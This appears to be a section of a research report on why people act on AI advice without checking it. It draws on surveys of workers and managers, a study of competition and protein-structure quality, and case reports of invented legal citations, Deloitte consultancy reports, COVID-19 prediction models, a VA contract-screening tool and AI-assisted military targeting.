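### Do AI users make the same trades?

If the returns of AI-driven funds rose and fell together more than those of other funds, that would be one sign of correlated errors among investors. Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in the August 2025 version of their paper. In a later version, issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research, they report the opposite and present it as evidence against the fear that AI makes investors act alike.

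Because the finding reversed between drafts, it does not firmly support either conclusion. It also concerns AI-driven funds in general, many of which may have built their own models on their own data. Funds that ask ChatGPT similar questions could behave more alike. Funds can also earn different returns in normal times and still sell the same assets in a crisis, when similar behaviour does the most harm.

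Sheng and colleagues' method comes closer to the question because it links many funds' trades to one language model's scores. If more funds buy what ChatGPT rates highly, their trades should become more alike. But the method measures reliance by how much of a fund's trading the scores explain, so a fund that regularly trades against ChatGPT would also appear to rely on it. To measure herding, researchers would also have to compare the direction of the funds' trades.

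### Scientists who fear being scooped

Scientists have competed to publish first since long before AI. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive independently scores every structure on measures such as resolution, the finest detail visible in the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition lowers quality.

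Their model resembles the preemption models described earlier. A scientist who keeps working improves the result but risks another team publishing first. She should stop when another week's improvement is worth less than the chance of being scooped that week multiplied by what she would lose. If the chance is 2% and being scooped would take away a fifth of the paper's value, another week has to raise that value by at least 0.4%. Important proteins attract more teams, which raises the weekly risk, so the model predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important problems.

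Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected. Instead, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th):

| | Difference for high-potential structures |
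|---|---|
| Chance that teams were racing | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, or 11% |
| Quality score | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.7 standard deviations is large enough to move a typical structure from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 24th percentile. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the structure, in case important proteins are harder to solve, the quality gap shrank by only a tenth. It was about a quarter smaller when they compared structures by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics cannot explain most of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

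The most useful comparison is with researchers who have less reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell with importance less steeply for these groups than for other researchers, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply if important proteins were simply harder to map. This supports competition as the cause, provided that difficulty rises with importance in the same way for both groups' proteins.

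These groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, yet their structures scored better. This is partly because they worked on simpler proteins and did not wait to write a paper before depositing a structure. Still, the comparison shows that speed alone need not reduce quality. In the other laboratories, competition seems to have reduced the time spent improving the structures.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality-control checks. This is close to the missing experiment described earlier, since only the perceived competition changed. However, what researchers report in a survey can differ from what they do in the laboratory.

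According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, a scooped project is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and its paper receives 21% fewer citations. These losses are much smaller than in the example of two firms, where second place was worth 60% less than first and both firms skipped the check. The biologists still cut corners, probably in part because they also lost little by depositing a mediocre structure.

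Later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost to haste, but improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $2.3–6.6 billion since the archive began in 1971, or roughly 19,000–55,000 repeated experiments. With a wider range of cost estimates, the total is $1.5–8.8 billion.

The biologists were deciding how long to keep improving their own results, whereas a user of AI advice decides whether to check a result that already exists. More work on a structure usually improves it a little, while checking good advice may change nothing. The size of the effect therefore does not carry over to AI advice, but the study makes it more believable that rivalry leads experts to take less care, even when their reputations are at stake.

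Scientists still rushed even though anyone can look up the quality scores of a protein structure. A rule requiring firms to disclose how well they had checked AI advice might likewise change little unless clients rewarded the careful firms.

Researchers could adapt the structural-genomics comparison to AI advice. They would need two groups that ask the same system similar questions, where only one group gains by answering first. They would also need a record of how often each group checks an independent source. If the groups check equally often on easy and unimportant questions, but the difference between them grows with the reward for being first, competition would be the likely reason.

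## Surveys of workers and managers

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they skipped reviewing AI-written code because they felt hurried or because they trusted the tool. Company records can show that nobody reviewed the code, but not why. Survey answers depend heavily on the question, and figures that seem contradictory often describe the same habits.

### The largest survey

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and more than 32,000 of the respondents were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the university team ran it independently.

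The study asked employees who used AI how often they had relied on its output at work "without evaluating the information". Of these, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The study's headline figure of 66% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who did this once or twice. By the same method, 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI.

In answer to another question, 56% of employees said they verified the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it, and only 4% said they never did. Since this 56% and the 66% who said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it add up to 122%, at least 22% of these employees must have said both. The two answers are consistent if these employees usually verify AI output but sometimes don't.

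Questions that ask whether workers have "ever" skipped a check also count more people as use grows. A worker who skips the check 2% of the time has a 64% chance of having skipped it at least once after 50 uses, compared with 18% after ten. Pressure to use AI more often would therefore raise the 66% even if everyone stayed as careful as before. Occasional lapses cannot explain the whole figure, though, because many employees answered "sometimes" or more.

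However, people who only reread an answer may count that as "evaluating" it, so the share who have acted on unverified advice is probably higher than 66%.

### A question about sources

A later survey came closer to asking about independent checks. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium asked 837 UK workers who used AI how often they "check or verify the output before using it". The example given in the question, which was put to them in April 2026, was looking at original sources or references.

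| How often they check | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| Usually | 24% |
| Sometimes | 31% |
| Rarely | 15% |
| Never | 10% |

The share of workers in this table who check AI output depends on the cutoff used. 20% say they always check it, 44% usually or always do, and 90% do so at least occasionally. University students gave similar answers, with 43% usually or always checking.

The table counts people, so it doesn't measure how much advice goes unchecked. Someone who gets 50 answers a day and checks 80% of them leaves ten unchecked, which is more than a colleague who asks one question a day and never checks. The question also didn't distinguish important uses from trivial ones. The workers' most common uses of AI were summarising information, editing text and drafting messages, while 18% had used it to support planning or decisions. The author of an email can often see whether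 a draft is right without consulting a source, so some people who rarely check may be acting sensibly.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Many of the more striking figures come from polls that companies commission to publicise their products. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, October 2026) reports a poll of 2,000 UK workers that Censuswide ran for O'Reilly, which sells technical training. Only 24% verified AI answers before proceeding, and 39% had acted on answers that were inaccurate or unsuitable. The first figure is close to King's College London's 20% if it counts only people who check every time, but the two surveys' results differ widely if it counts everyone who ever checks.

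Another Censuswide poll, for the AI company UnlikelyAI, seems to show the opposite. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* reports that staff in large UK organisations spend almost as much time checking or redoing AI output as they spend using AI. If only 24% of them did all this work, each would spend about four hours on it for every hour of AI use. That is hard to believe, so the 24% probably leaves out many people who check some of the time. Large organisations may also be more careful than others.

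Business leaders do not seem to check AI output more than their staff do. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a November 2026 survey of UK leaders by GWI, a consumer research company. In the survey, 29% said they verified AI output most of the time, 31% did so occasionally, and 36% cross-checked it with a different AI tool. These shares add up to 96%, which suggests that each leader could choose only one answer. Some of the 36% may therefore check as often as the 29%, but with a second AI tool that can repeat the first one's mistakes.

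People in technical jobs report more checking. In a survey of UK technology workers by the recruitment company La Fosse, 37% said they always verified AI output, according to SecurityBrief UK. In a study by ISC2, which certifies computer-security professionals, 63% said they often had to review and validate AI output because of concerns about accuracy, according to ITPro. These workers may know more about how AI fails, or their mistakes may be easier to trace to them.

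| Survey | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Verify most of the time or always | 56% |
| King's College London | UK workers who use AI | Check usually or always | 44% |
| La Fosse, in SecurityBrief UK | UK technology workers | Always verify | 37% |
| GWI, in ITPro | UK business leaders | Verify most of the time | 29% |
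| O'Reilly, in Cawley | UK workers | Verify before proceeding | 24% |

Figures for harm vary even more. Of the leaders GWI surveyed, 56% had made a major decision on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. *AI in the Workforce*, a page published by La Fosse itself, reports that 93% of top executives said AI-informed decisions had used inaccurate data. These executives were answering for a whole company, so one bad decision by anyone was enough for a yes. Combining several admissions also raises a figure. Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, found in *The UK’s AI policies are stronger than its verification habits* that 70% of AI users had done at least one of three things: passed on work they had not adequately verified, work they did not understand, or work they could not defend.

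### Workers who put human judgment first

An American survey seems to show much more caution. In June 2026, Resume Now, a company that helps people write CVs, asked 1,006 employed US adults where they turn first when making decisions at work. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that 74% relied on their own judgment first, 23% asked colleagues or managers, and 3% turned to AI. When AI and a coworker disagreed, 72% said they would follow the coworker.

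This finding barely conflicts with the other surveys, because it concerns whose opinion comes first. A worker can form an opinion, ask an AI system for a second one, and then adopt the AI's answer without checking it. The sample also included people who do not use AI, and 28% had not been using it at work a year earlier.

For urgent decisions with high stakes, the share of people who would rely on their own judgment fell from 74% to 60%. Most of the change was towards colleagues, whom 33% would turn to, up from 23%, while the share who would lean on AI rose from 3% to 7%. Human Resources Director describes the preference for human judgment as even stronger under pressure, but the figures show a slight shift towards AI. The answers were about imagined situations, and people may act differently when they face a real deadline.

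### How honest the answers are

Gillespie and colleagues warn that their survey, though anonymous, may understate complacent use of AI because respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. The same tendency would inflate the share who say they verify AI output.

A King's College London survey suggests that people judge AI's effect on their own thinking more favourably than its effect on other people's. Opinium asked half of a sample of 2,000 whether AI was making their own ability to think for themselves better or worse, and asked the other half about people in general. Only 27% thought their own thinking had got worse, while 60% thought other people's had. Some of the gap arises because people who don't use AI cannot report an effect on themselves, but excluding them raises the 27% only to about a third. Some respondents may really be less affected than other people, but not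 everyone who believes this about themselves can be right.

Companies that commission surveys have a commercial interest in the results. A firm that sells training benefits if checking looks rare, and one that sells more reliable AI benefits if checking looks expensive. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, but it does not make their numbers false.

### Pressure to use AI

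How much pressure workers report also depends on the question's wording. In Britain, YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that only 25% of workers who use AI do so because their employer makes them. King's College London found that 25% of all UK workers felt encouraged by their employer to use AI, 17% felt discouraged, and 42% had received no clear guidance. Figures are much higher when the question uses the word "expected". A survey reported in HRTech Cube's *AI Boosts Output Demands, 3 in 10 Workers Report Higher Load* found that managers expected or required 60% of workers to use AI, but only 21% described it as a requirement.

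Younger staff may feel the pressure most. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the human-resources association SHRM, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers report pressure to use AI. *AI at Work* (Shein, 2025) describes a survey of 1,047 professionals by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, in which 22% felt compelled to use AI where they lacked confidence and 16% had pretended to use it.

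Pressure to use AI is different from pressure to skip checking its output, and it can waste time. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* reports a November 2026 survey by the company JobAssist in which 52% of workers had used AI for a task they believed they could finish faster without it. The survey also found that 34% had held back negative feedback because their leaders encouraged AI. If staff hide disappointing results, managers will think the tools are more reliable than they are and see less need for checks.

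Pressure leads to unchecked advice more directly through workload. In the survey HRTech Cube reports, 45% of workers said their managers explicitly mentioned AI when giving them more work, and 59% said AI had increased the pressure to perform. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, or 20 minutes with AI plus 20 minutes to check the result. A manager who counts only the first 20 minutes will assign three tasks an hour. Three tasks take two hours with checking, so the worker can finish them in one hour only by checking none.

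Managers have some reason not to count the time spent checking AI output. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business says there is commercial pressure to advertise the three minutes an AI agent needs to prepare loan documents and leave out the hours people spend verifying them.

### Fear of falling behind

Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. The share was 56% in emerging economies and 42% in advanced ones. These employees were worried about their own careers, and people can have that worry even in a company with no serious competitor.

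King's College London reports results from an Opinium survey of 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses with more than ten employees. Opinium asked the 460 whose businesses used AI to choose up to three main reasons for using it. A quarter chose keeping up with competitors, compared with 62% for increasing productivity, 52% for improving quality or accuracy, and 37% for reducing costs.

The 25% could understate the role of competition, since a firm may cut costs because a rival has done so. It could also overstate the role of fear, since keeping up with competitors is normal in business. Pressure from above was more common. Of all 506 decision-makers, 64% said that investors, shareholders or senior leaders encouraged their organisation to use AI, and 9% said they discouraged it.

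These answers do not show whether firms that worry about competitors check AI advice less. Opinium surveyed employers and workers separately, so a manager's reasons for using AI cannot be matched with the habits of that manager's staff. Competitive pressure might instead lead a firm to check more, if its customers would leave after a bad mistake.

### Strain and careless use

Gillespie and colleagues compared strain at work and AI habits in the same employees, and found that those who felt more strain also reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. If both measures followed bell curves, about 60% of the more strained half of employees would be in the more complacent half, compared with 40% of the less strained half.

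Gillespie and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pressure contributes to complacent use, but complacent use could also cause strain, because employees who pass on AI mistakes may have to deal with the consequences. Overloaded employees may also use AI more, which gives them more opportunities to skip a check.

The same study also found weak evidence in the opposite direction. Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts critical engagement, meaning habits such as verifying output and considering a tool's limitations. Employees who reported more negative effects of AI, including a heavier workload and more stress, engaged slightly more critically (a coefficient of 0.06). Knowledge of AI had a much stronger positive association with critical engagement (0.41), and trust in AI had a negative one (−0.24). The model did not include competition or the fear of being left behind.

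These surveys record the pressure people feel and the habits they report, but they cannot show that one causes the other. For example, Gillespie and colleagues found that employees were most likely to upload sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools if their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), and least likely if it had no policy (33%). They suggest that bans may not work, but an ineffective ban seems unlikely to double the share of employees who upload such material. Companies may instead introduce bans because staff are already uploading it.

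Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards. According to American Banker, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, expects the two to combine. If a bank rewards reviewers for finishing a process quickly, she said, they will probably defer to the AI and approve its work.

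## Case reports from courts, consultancies, hospitals, government and war

Unlike surveys of general habits, court rulings, released letters and press investigations describe individual decisions. They often include the advice, the check that someone could have made and the reason they gave for not making it. In the cases below, people acted under court deadlines, an epidemic, a presidential order and a war. None of those quoted blamed the risk that a competitor would get ahead.

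### Invented citations in court

Chatbots asked for supporting case law sometimes cite rulings that do not exist or quote words that no judge wrote. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The list leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court addressed. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor that downloaded it.

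*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a Louisiana ruling of 18 May 2026. A lawyer in a personal-injury case used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of the trial. After a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

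After the clerk caught the errors, the lawyer made a second request to the system that had produced them. He could have checked the seven quotations against published rulings in perhaps an hour. According to the judge's order, he had believed the output was accurate, and AFP mentions no deadline in his case. Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

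A $1,000 fine gives a lawyer little financial reason to check a chatbot's citations. If checking takes an hour worth $300 and would catch every error, the fine alone justifies it only when the lawyer has more than a 30% chance of being caught with an invented citation. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. A fine of that size lowers the threshold to 2%, and the damage to a lawyer's reputation lowers it further. But a lawyer who trusts the chatbot will assume the chance is near zero and skip the check in either case.

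That trust is hard to justify even for specialised products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and co-authors in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Newer versions may hallucinate less, but a lawyer would have to test them to know.

### What the lawyers said

Straight Arrow News, The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) and KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describe lawyers who gave, or whose judges inferred, a variety of reasons:

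| Who filed | How it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A solo practitioner in South Carolina | He drafted a motion in a hurry over a weekend and relied on Microsoft's Copilot, which the court thought he did not fully understand | Compulsory training, no fine |
| A lawyer before Nebraska's highest court | He said he had uploaded a working draft by mistake, and denied using AI | The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline |
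| Four lawyers in Kansas | One used ChatGPT, and the other three signed without checking | Fines of $12,000 in total |
| A federal prosecutor in North Carolina | He filed an AI-drafted brief without adequate review | He resigned after 30 years in practice |

Of these four, only the South Carolina case clearly involves haste. AFP reports, citing Charlotin's data, that time pressure is making the problem worse, but a lawyer short of time can often cite fewer cases or ask the court for an extension. In Kansas, three additional signatures added no check, perhaps because each lawyer supposed that another had read the cases.

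Checking is also harder for some people on the list than for others. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases. Someone without legal training may not know where to look up a ruling or how to tell whether it supports the argument. The cases involving lawyers and judges are stronger evidence that people skip easy checks. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges issued error-filled rulings in 2025 after failing to verify AI output.

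People who don't check AI advice often harm someone else. A New York federal court decided a whole case against a client because the lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings. In what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction used police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Opponents and courts also spend time looking for rulings that do not exist.

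### Have sanctions reduced the filings?

Penalties have risen, but the number of cases has not obviously fallen. KIOS reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in March 2026, possibly a record, and that Charlotin thought the rate of new cases was still increasing. He had counted more than 1,200 cases by then. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a short blog note, gives 1,545 on 4 June, and the October count was 2,184.

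The list therefore grew by at most about 5.6 cases a day between early April and early June, and by about 5.0 a day between June and October. The growth may have stopped accelerating, but these figures are a poor test of whether sanctions work. Courts rule months after a lawyer files, Charlotin relies partly on tips from the public, and he adds old cases when he learns of them. Lawyers are also using AI more, so they could have become more careful on average without the number of cases falling.

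Some lawyers keep filing unverified AI output even after a court has caught them. The National Law Review describes an attorney at one of the largest American firms who lost a motion after a bankruptcy judge in Alabama found that her authorities did not support her claims. Her request for reconsideration contained more invented citations. The judge removed her from the case, and her firm paid over $55,000 in the other side's legal fees. The first ruling should have removed any doubt that the technology was unreliable, so ignorance of it cannot explain the second filing.

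Courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Other courts require lawyers to label AI-generated text to help readers decide which briefs to check. Joe Patrice, a lawyer and journalist, told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of almost all legal software and every document would carry one.

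Making citations easier to check may help more than raising fines. Charlotin offers a program that checks references automatically, so he has a commercial interest in the problem he documents. A program that compares each citation with a court database would catch invented cases in seconds. It would be less reliable at catching real cases that do not support the argument, so somebody still has to read the cases cited.

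### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Clients hire consultants partly to avoid checking the work themselves. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. After publication, Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the report, according to an Associated Press story in Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

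One reference was to a book that a colleague of Rudge's had supposedly written. Rudge, an expert in the field, told the Associated Press that he knew at once something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and its title sounded preposterous. He thought another error was more serious, because the report misquoted a judge in what was effectively an audit of whether the department had followed the law. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that Deloitte quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

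Deloitte used AI for tasks that look clerical. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, the firm explained that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI models, just before it issued the documents. The team gave the tools a prepared summary of the court case to shorten and a list of sources from which to complete and format the citations. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but not to these two uses. People may check such output less because they think the AI is only tidying material they have already verified.

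A full check was affordable. The final report had about 140 numbered footnotes, and at ten minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in about three working days. If a day cost A$2,000, the check would have cost A$6,000, or 1.4% of the contract. After the errors became public, department staff checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review. Next to several, they wrote that they could not find the source.

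The department had also come close to noticing the problem before delivery. On 1 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting faults, nine of them broken links in footnotes. Some links led to missing pages and others contained a stray space. Genuine references often have broken links too, so the official understandably treated these as formatting faults.

The same email set a tight timetable, with comments due on 2 July, corrections on 3 July and delivery on 4 July. Neither Deloitte nor the department blamed this timetable for the errors. In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology six weeks later (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements are consistent if the staff's review fell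 short of the firm's own rules.

On the day a journalist asked about the references, Deloitte drafted a statement saying that the content of each cited article was accurate and that a few titles did not fully match. The department declined to approve it. According to correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw complained in September that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract.

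It is unclear how much harm the errors did beyond lost credibility and time spent on corrections. Deloitte and the department both maintained that the recommendations did not change. Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because other evidence supports its conclusions, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. If the conclusions did not depend on the invented references, the references did little damage to the advice, but they made it impossible for readers to verify it by following its sources.

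### Disclosure, and a second refund

The revised report disclosed the use of AI, and governments then focused on disclosure. Oberon Review describes an Australian plan to make consultancies declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, and to hold them fully responsible for the result through contract clauses. In Canada, a province changed its contract templates ten days after journalists found fake citations in a C$1.6 million Deloitte report on its health workforce, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

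A third case suggests that disclosing AI use is not enough to prevent errors. In 2026, Deloitte produced an A$166,000 report for Western Australia on merging three universities, and stated in it that AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The report still contained invented references, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which draws on the Guardian's investigation. One web link contained a trace showing that it came from ChatGPT.

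The sums were also wrong. One merger scenario listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Another listed A$396 million and A$116 million but gave the total as A$823 million instead of A$512 million. A person could have made these errors as easily as an AI system, and the published accounts do not establish which did. Simple addition would have revealed them, but nobody had added up the figures before the government received them. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with finding the mistakes.

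None of these accounts mentions a deadline or a rival bidder as the reason. The state responded more harshly than the federal government. It asked for the whole fee back and suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. A suspension puts future income at risk, so it could matter more to a large firm than an A$166,000 refund. The state had been told that the errors did not affect the modelling or the conclusions, and it planned to keep using the report's data alongside new information.

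### Prediction models in the COVID-19 epidemic

Hospitals faced a different pressure in early 2020, when doctors had to decide who needed intensive care for a disease they had never seen. Researchers responded with hundreds of models meant to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how patients would fare. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed them for the BMJ in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. The review's final update, in 2022, covered 731 new models or tests of existing ones.

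Of the 606 models that predicted the course of the disease or the risk of catching it, Wynants and colleagues judged 545 to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk. The most common faults were too few patients and inadequate tests of performance. Even the sounder models did worse on new patients. A common measure of performance is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the bad outcome than to one who does not. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Among studies at low risk of bias, scores ranged from 77% to 93% in those that developed a model and from 56% to 78% in those that tested one on other patients.

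Models that read chest scans for COVID-19 fared no better. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 studies, examined the 62 that passed their quality screening, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some researchers had used scans of young children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults.

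These counts show how unreliable the available advice was, but not how many doctors followed it, because most of the models never reached a hospital ward. But Ross (2020) reported in the health publication STAT that dozens of US hospitals were using the deterioration index made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on COVID-19 patients before they knew whether it worked for the new disease. The index combines measurements such as breathing rate and oxygen level into a score for how likely a patient is to get worse.

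The hospitals could check the score against their own patients' outcomes, which took weeks and some statistical skill. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) reports such a check at the University of Michigan, covering 392 admissions from about ten weeks of the first wave. Of these patients, 103 died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. At a high alarm threshold, 74% of the patients the index flagged had one of these outcomes, but it flagged only 39% of the patients who had one.

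A high score was therefore a useful warning, but a score below that threshold did not show that a patient was safe. A hospital risked little by using the index to add attention before the results were in, but if it used the index to withdraw attention, it could have missed about six in ten of the patients who deteriorated. The Michigan researchers measured the score's accuracy and did not trace any injury to its use, so the case is evidence of unverified adoption in an emergency but not of resulting harm.

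Hospitals have since started to test such tools more often, but many still don't. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Testing can also change which tool a hospital should prefer. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores in seven hospitals. Epic's index did slightly worse than NEWS, a simple points system that nurses can work out by hand. A score that Edelson and Churpek had helped to develop performed best, so that result needs independent confirmation.

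### Contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

A government can also create an emergency by setting itself a deadline. In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, an engineer from the cost-cutting team DOGE quickly wrote a program that used a language model to flag contracts as ones the department could do without. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) obtained the code and a list of its results for ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*.

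The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. The model also misread the value of more than a thousand contracts as $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Staff could have checked the values against the department's payment records in minutes. Judging whether a hospital needed a service would have taken longer, because staff would have had to ask the people who used it.

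ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, agreed that the program made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. He and the department said staff had reviewed the contracts before any were cancelled. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and little room to do so.

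The 30-day deadline is well documented here and explains why someone would use a program to sort tens of thousands of contracts. It does not prove that the program decided any particular case. Officials may have wanted to cancel some of the two dozen contracts anyway, and a contract on the list could have been cancelled after a careful review, a hasty one or none. The order of work still matters, as it did in the time-pressure experiments, because once a contract is marked for cancellation, its defenders have to prove that the department needs it.

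### Targets in Gaza and Iran

In war, the people harmed by a mistaken recommendation have no part in the decision and usually cannot appeal it. For *+972 Magazine*'s investigation *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said that it rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target.

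According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred people by hand, found that the system had identified about 90% of them correctly, and then let officers rely on its list. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The sample could not show which people these were, and because each error may kill someone, every case still needed to be examined individually. The military disputes that officers ever used the system's output in this way.

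The officers also described pressure from commanders to produce more targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 18 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. Better evidence might require days of surveillance for each person, which would take far more resources. These calculations use the disputed figures, but they suggest that there were options between a 20-second check and no review at all.

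Outsiders cannot work out how many deaths followed from unverified advice. The officers told Abraham that commanders had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, so a strike could have killed many civilians even if the target was correctly identified. The military replied that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

Accounts of American operations have since mentioned AI-supported targeting more often. In March 2026, the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the system, that the US military's Maven Smart System, working with Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. They could make that decision after hours of checking or after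 a glance, and outsiders could not tell which without knowing how long officers spent on each target and what evidence they had besides the system's output.

### What never becomes a case

Case reports, like the incident databases discussed earlier, leave out unchecked AI advice that turns out to be correct. A lawyer who files ten unchecked citations that all turn out to be real does not appear in Charlotin's list. The lawyer would not appear in the OECD's AI incident monitor either. Its entry *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) counts fake citations as an incident because they led directly to harm.

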